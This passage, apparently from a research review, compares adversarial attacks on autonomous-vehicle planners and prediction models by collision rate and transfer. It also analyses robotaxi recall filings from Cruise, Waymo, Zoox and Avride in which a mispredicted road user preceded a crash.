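None of these studies compares a planner-optimized attack with one that maximizes a predictor's ADE, using the same predictor, planner, scenes and limits on motion. The closest comparisons involve displacement of the AV's own plan.

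*Off the Rails* compares several attack objectives under the same limit on pixel changes. One baseline maximizes the planner's training error, which partly measures distance from recorded human driving. Another maximizes the change in the network's internal image features. A third, DP-Attacker, is designed to disrupt the process that generates paths.

| Planner | Collisions, no attack | Training error | Image features | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
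|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1% | 9% | 1% | 21% | 38% |
| GTRS-DP | 11% | 30% | 16% | 18% | 51% |
| GTRS-Aug | 10% | 31% | 11% | 31% | 45% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8% | 8% | 6% | 8% | 26% |

DERAIL caused the most collisions with every planner. The generic attacks caused no clear increase in collisions for GTRS-Dense, so a test that used only those attacks would have made that planner look safe.

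Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the objective of their search against P3. Maximizing the distance between the AV's plan and the human driver's path moved the two furthest apart, to an average of 7.1 m, but produced collisions in only 14.8% of scenes. Maximizing a collision cost produced collisions in 30.6% of scenes, with an average distance of 5.3 m.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, forecasting error was also a poor guide to collision rates. The attack raised the driving system NMP's forecasting error at five seconds by only 15%, from 2.80 m to 3.21 m, but collisions rose from 14.5% to 42.2%. When they altered five vehicles instead of one, P3's score for predicting which areas would be occupied fell from 45.9 to 30.5, yet collisions also fell, from 32.0% to 26.9%. They suggest that feasible attacks are harder to find when several vehicles have to move together.

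The altered vehicles could create real conflicts as well as forecasting errors, so these results do not show that forecasts were unimportant. Running the same attacks with both true and predicted paths, as in the four-run comparison for missed conflicts, would separate the two causes.

### Transfer to other planners

An attack designed for one planner is less of a threat if it fails against others. Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer, using four driving systems. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision, also for the original scenes. IL is a network that imitates human driving, and PLT is a modular system.

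| Scenes designed against | Driven by IL | Driven by NMP | Driven by PLT | Driven by P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

The scenes designed against P3 transferred best. They raised PLT's collision rate by 10 percentage points, about half the increase caused by scenes designed against PLT itself. But PLT and P3 crashed less often in the scenes designed against IL than in the original ones. Without the original collision rates in the first row, the rates of 9.5% and 6.8% might have looked like weak but successful transfer.

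Pixel changes transferred worse. DERAIL had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and GTRS, which process images differently. Among the GTRS versions, changes designed against GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%. The paper reports 100% success for these transfers, but it counts any drop in the driving score as a success. In one patch test, a random pattern also achieved 100% success without changing the number of collisions.

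The reacting opponents lowered the scores of all seven planners, by 4.2 points for Plan-R1, which they were trained against, and by 1.3 to 3.1 points for the others. This broader transfer makes sense because a car that blocks the road is a problem for any planner, whereas a pixel pattern may exploit the details of one network.

The researchers who copied SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive also tested whether training on attacks against one planner protects the other. DiffusionDrive's closed-loop collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2% after training on 50 scenes optimized against it, but only to 30.8% with scenes optimized against SparseDrive. Simple scripted scenes, paired with escape paths from the same method, also gave 30.8%, so for DiffusionDrive the attacks optimized against SparseDrive were no more useful than scripted ones. The source of the scenes mattered less for SparseDrive, whose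 collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% with its own scenes and to 15.7% with DiffusionDrive's.

### Whether the AV could have escaped

A crash that no AV could avoid is little evidence of a flaw in the planner. Wang and colleagues allowed only altered paths that stayed clear of the human driver's recorded path, so at least one collision-free path existed in each scene. Rempe and colleagues kept the other vehicles' attack paths fixed and searched for a safe path for the AV. They found one for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes, so about 24% of all attacked scenes had an avoidable crash. Collisions from behind were avoidable least often, because they usually depended on a careless following driver.

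The study with the copied planners uses a stricter test, in which the escape path must begin after a one-second reaction delay and stay at least 4 m from the adversarial vehicle. The researchers rejected 15% of their attacks because no such path existed.

Like the true-path drives in the four-run comparison, these checks rely on hindsight. They show that an AV with a perfect forecast could have escaped, but not that a realistic predictor would have given enough warning. An escape may also require a manoeuvre that the planner cannot perform, such as leaving the lane.

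*World Models as Adversaries* does not report checking whether the AV could have escaped each attack. This matters less for its main result, because the attackers mostly reduced the AVs' progress and safety margin rather than causing collisions.

*Off the Rails* has the clearest evidence that the crashes were avoidable, because the traffic is the same with and without the attack. DiffusionDrive crashed in 1% of scenes with the original images and 38% with the altered ones, so in at least 37% of scenes the same planner could have avoided the crash with intact camera images.

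## Robotaxi recalls in which a wrong prediction preceded a crash

Almost all the crashes in the attack studies happened in simulation. On public roads, at least six robotaxi crashes between 2022 and 2025 followed a wrong prediction of another road user's motion. Neither the companies nor the US regulator NHTSA linked any of them to an attack.

Most of what is known about these crashes comes from recall filings. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files. The company writes the description of the defect and has an interest in how the crash looks. The form has a field for the cause, but in the first three filings below it contains only "NR", for "not reported". This section therefore takes the causes from the descriptions and from what the companies said elsewhere.

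### A left turn in front of a speeding car

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began an unprotected left turn, in which no signal holds back oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise's software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The Prius then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

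Scott (2022) reported in *Self-Driving Cruise Taxi Crashes With Passengers On Board* that the AV had three passengers and the Prius had two occupants. People from both cars were treated for injuries that Cruise described as "allegedly minor".

This crash involved both a false conflict and a missed one. The AV braked because it predicted that the Prius would turn right, and it stopped in the middle of the intersection, in the Prius's actual path. Since the Prius hit only the rear quarter panel, the AV probably needed another metre or two to get clear, which would have taken less than half a second at a turning speed of 5 m/s. Stopping was more dangerous than continuing, as it was with the slow pedestrian in Zhao and Soatto's tests.

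Cruise argued that it was reasonable to expect the Prius to turn right because of its lane, but its speed suggested that it would not. Taking a corner with a 15 m radius at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres allow. The Prius would have had to slow down a lot before turning, and the filing does not mention whether it did.

It's also unclear how much the forecast contributed to the crash. Cruise told NHTSA that the AV had to choose between "two different risk scenarios", which suggests that the software had evaluated more than one possible future. If so, the planner's choice mattered too. According to a summary by the regulator, quoted in CarSifu's *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, the software could predict the other vehicle's path incorrectly "or be insufficiently reactive", which leaves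 both explanations open. The police report put most of the fault on the Prius.

More emergency braking would not have helped, because emergency braking had stopped the AV in the intersection. The AV could have waited for the Prius to pass before turning, or perhaps completed the turn. ABC 17 News' *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* reports that a Cruise spokeswoman declined to say what the car could have done differently.

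After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area they served. It updated the software on July 6 and gradually allowed the turns again. The recall covered 80 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company filed the report because NHTSA suggested it as the way to inform the public.

Cruise determined that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. This resembles the test proposed earlier for missed conflicts, which reruns the same scene with a better forecast. But the update made other changes besides improving prediction, and the filing includes no details of the analysis.

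### A bus with a hidden front half

On March 23, 2023, an articulated city bus, with two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The car's software detected both sections at first. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section blocked the car's view of the front one, and within a few seconds the bus began to slow down.

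NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a crash in which an AV's software calculated that the hidden front section of an articulated bus was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The AV therefore began braking too late and hit the back of the bus.

Nobody was hurt in the crash. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* put the impact speed at about 10 mph (16 km/h) and called the damage minor, while Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the AV. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles and had updated all of them within two days of the crash.

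This was a missed conflict, like those in the laboratory attacks. The delay may have been very short, though the AV's approach speed and braking rate are not public. Suppose it approached at 9 m/s (32 km/h), braked at 6 m/s² and hit a stationary bus at 10 mph. Braking about 0.2 seconds sooner would have given it the extra 1.7 m it needed to stop.

The error that Cruise attributes to prediction was partly a tracking error, because the software treated the front of the bus as moving when the whole bus was slowing down. This matters for the fix, because a better predictor given the same false information could have made the same mistake.

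The rear of the bus was in plain view, so a brake that relied on the bus's measured distance and speed could have reacted sooner. Cruise did not explain in either of its accounts why no such safeguard prevented the crash. The reflexive planner may not have been independent enough of forecasts. It used them in 2022, when it braked for a predicted turn, and a false forecast could also have kept it from braking for the bus. In simulated attacks on OpenPilot, Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in an emergency brake that shares its data with the system it is supposed to check.

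### Two cars and one pickup

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove straight along the turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

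Both collisions happened at low relative speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports no injuries and minor damage, and neither car had riders. Waymo updated its cars between December 20 and January 12, and in February it filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles.

Waymo says the persistent mismatch in orientation between the pickup and the tow truck led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The explanation does not include the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the truck, as a towed vehicle normally would, and leave the AV's lane. Alternatively, it may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction its wheels or body pointed.

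The crashes were probably missed conflicts, since both AVs drove into the pickup ahead when it was already partly in their lane. But neither the filing nor Waymo's statement says whether the AVs braked or steered before contact. They could have moved to avoid a path the pickup never took, which would make the crashes a mixture like the 2022 crash.

An emergency braking system should have had time to act. An AV that is 2 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead can match its speed by braking at 6 m/s² before the gap shrinks by 0.4 m. But the system also has to determine whether the obstacle is in the AV's way, and the pickup covered only part of the lane. If the software predicted that the vehicles would pass side by side, it might not have braked even at a short distance. This is a guess, because Waymo has not discussed the emergency braking system.

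A warning from the first crash might have prevented the second. The several minutes between them may have been enough time to send other cars around the tow truck or stop them. The filing doesn't show whether anyone tried, or when Waymo's staff understood what had happened.

Two Waymo cars with the same weakness failed in similar ways when they met the same strange pickup, so a momentary sensor fault is an unlikely explanation. An attacker who found such an object could presumably use it against many cars in a fleet until the company changed the software, though nobody knows how many Waymo cars passed the pickup safely that day.

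### A car that stopped at the edge of the road

A later crash is the one most clearly attributed to prediction. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. The car was edging out of a driveway, and the robotaxi's software predicted that it would continue into the robotaxi's lane, but the car stopped instead. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) lists an "inaccurately confident prediction" as the cause.

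The AV slowed and steered right, according to the company's statement in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. This was presumably to pass behind the other car. Zoox said contact was unavoidable when that car stopped instead of crossing. The statement describes the car as approaching the lane "quickly", whereas the filing describes it as creeping forward, so the company's own accounts differ on the motion the predictor had as input.

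This was a false conflict. The AV hit the car whose motion it had mispredicted, because its evasive manoeuvre only worked if the forecast was right. In a needless stop, by contrast, the harm usually comes from traffic behind.

A planner that had allowed for the car stopping might have braked in its lane and steered only once it was clear what the car would do. Contingency planning is designed for this kind of situation, but an overconfident forecast may have left out the possibility that the car would stop. It is unknown whether the AV had room to brake. A vehicle braking at 8 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 40 mph but 11 m from 30 mph, which may help explain why the problem appeared in Zoox's simulations only above 40 mph.

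Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later it resumed service in areas where the cars stayed below 40 mph, and by April 17 it had installed new software on all 270 recalled vehicles.

### Braking for road users behind

Two other recalls involve forecasts of road users who approach from the rear. On April 28, 2024, a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle, moving from the left to the right side of its lane. According to Zoox's recall chronology, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" with the motorcycle and braked unnecessarily hard. The motorcycle then ran into the back of the vehicle.

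Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another motorcycle had hit a Zoox vehicle that braked too hard for a cyclist beside it. Zoox describes the braking as overcautious and does not mention a wrong forecast, so this crash is not one of the six. Both motorcyclists were injured, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). Both vehicles had a safety driver, but a driver has very little time to cancel a sudden stop before someone following closely hits the vehicle.

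NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation, which covered 258 vehicles, after Zoox updated its software and filed a recall.

NHTSA's investigation of hard braking by Cruise vehicles also ended in a recall, of 1,194 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (NHTSA, 2024) gives three possible reasons for the unexpected braking. The software could mispredict the path of a road user close behind, lose sensor precision at that short distance, or react wrongly to something ahead. Cruise does not say which reason applied to which crash, so none of the ten crashes that NHTSA counted can be attributed to a wrong prediction. The company also gave NHTSA data suggesting that its cars braked unexpectedly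 much less often than human drivers do.

### Recalls in 2026

More recent recalls have mostly concerned other faults. Waymo issued recalls because its cars drove past stopped school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), and entered closed freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Zoox's July recall was for a failure to detect heavy smoke (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

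In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving Avride, which provides rides through Uber in Dallas. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos of AVs changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for vehicles entering their lane. Wrong forecasts could produce both behaviors, but so could poor detection or a planner that accepts gaps that are too small.

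Avride's recall of 223 vehicles in August did not establish whether wrong predictions led to the crashes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which describes the AV's own driving, and never mentions prediction. The fix limited sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. These changes could reduce crashes whatever the original cause, so they don't show whether prediction was at fault. A human operator sat in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes, but Avride says the manoeuvres could come with too little warning for the operator to intervene.

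### How rare these failures are

The filings give little information about how often such crashes happen. Cruise reported that the 2022 crash was the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. With only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. For the bus crash, Cruise said its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision from the same problem. But the faulty code had been in use for only ten weeks, so some of those miles were driven before it was introduced and can't help estimate how often it failed.

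The number of recalls does not show how often prediction fails. A wrong forecast that makes a car brake on an empty street leaves no crash to investigate, and a recall filed after a crash may not mention prediction. Whether a company files a recall also depends partly on the regulator, which suggested Cruise's 2022 recall and requested its 2024 one.

These crashes show that a wrong forecast can lead to a collision despite a commercial driving system's fallbacks. The companies' diagnoses are reasonably credible on this point, because Cruise and Zoox tested their explanations in simulation and admitted faults in their own software. Still, a rare prediction error that an update has already fixed is a convenient explanation for a company to give. None of the companies published displacement errors, so the crashes cannot show how large an error has to be before it becomes dangerous.

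It is much less clear what an attacker could do with such weaknesses. Someone could tow a pickup at an angle on purpose, or speed along a turn lane and then go straight. But they would have to find the weakness before the company did, and the speeding driver would risk being in the crash. Most of the scenes were also visibly unusual, unlike Schumann and colleagues' 7 cm changes to a car's path. The exception is the car edging out of a driveway in Las Vegas, which any driver could copy without attracting attention, although Zoox has since changed the software that reacted to it.
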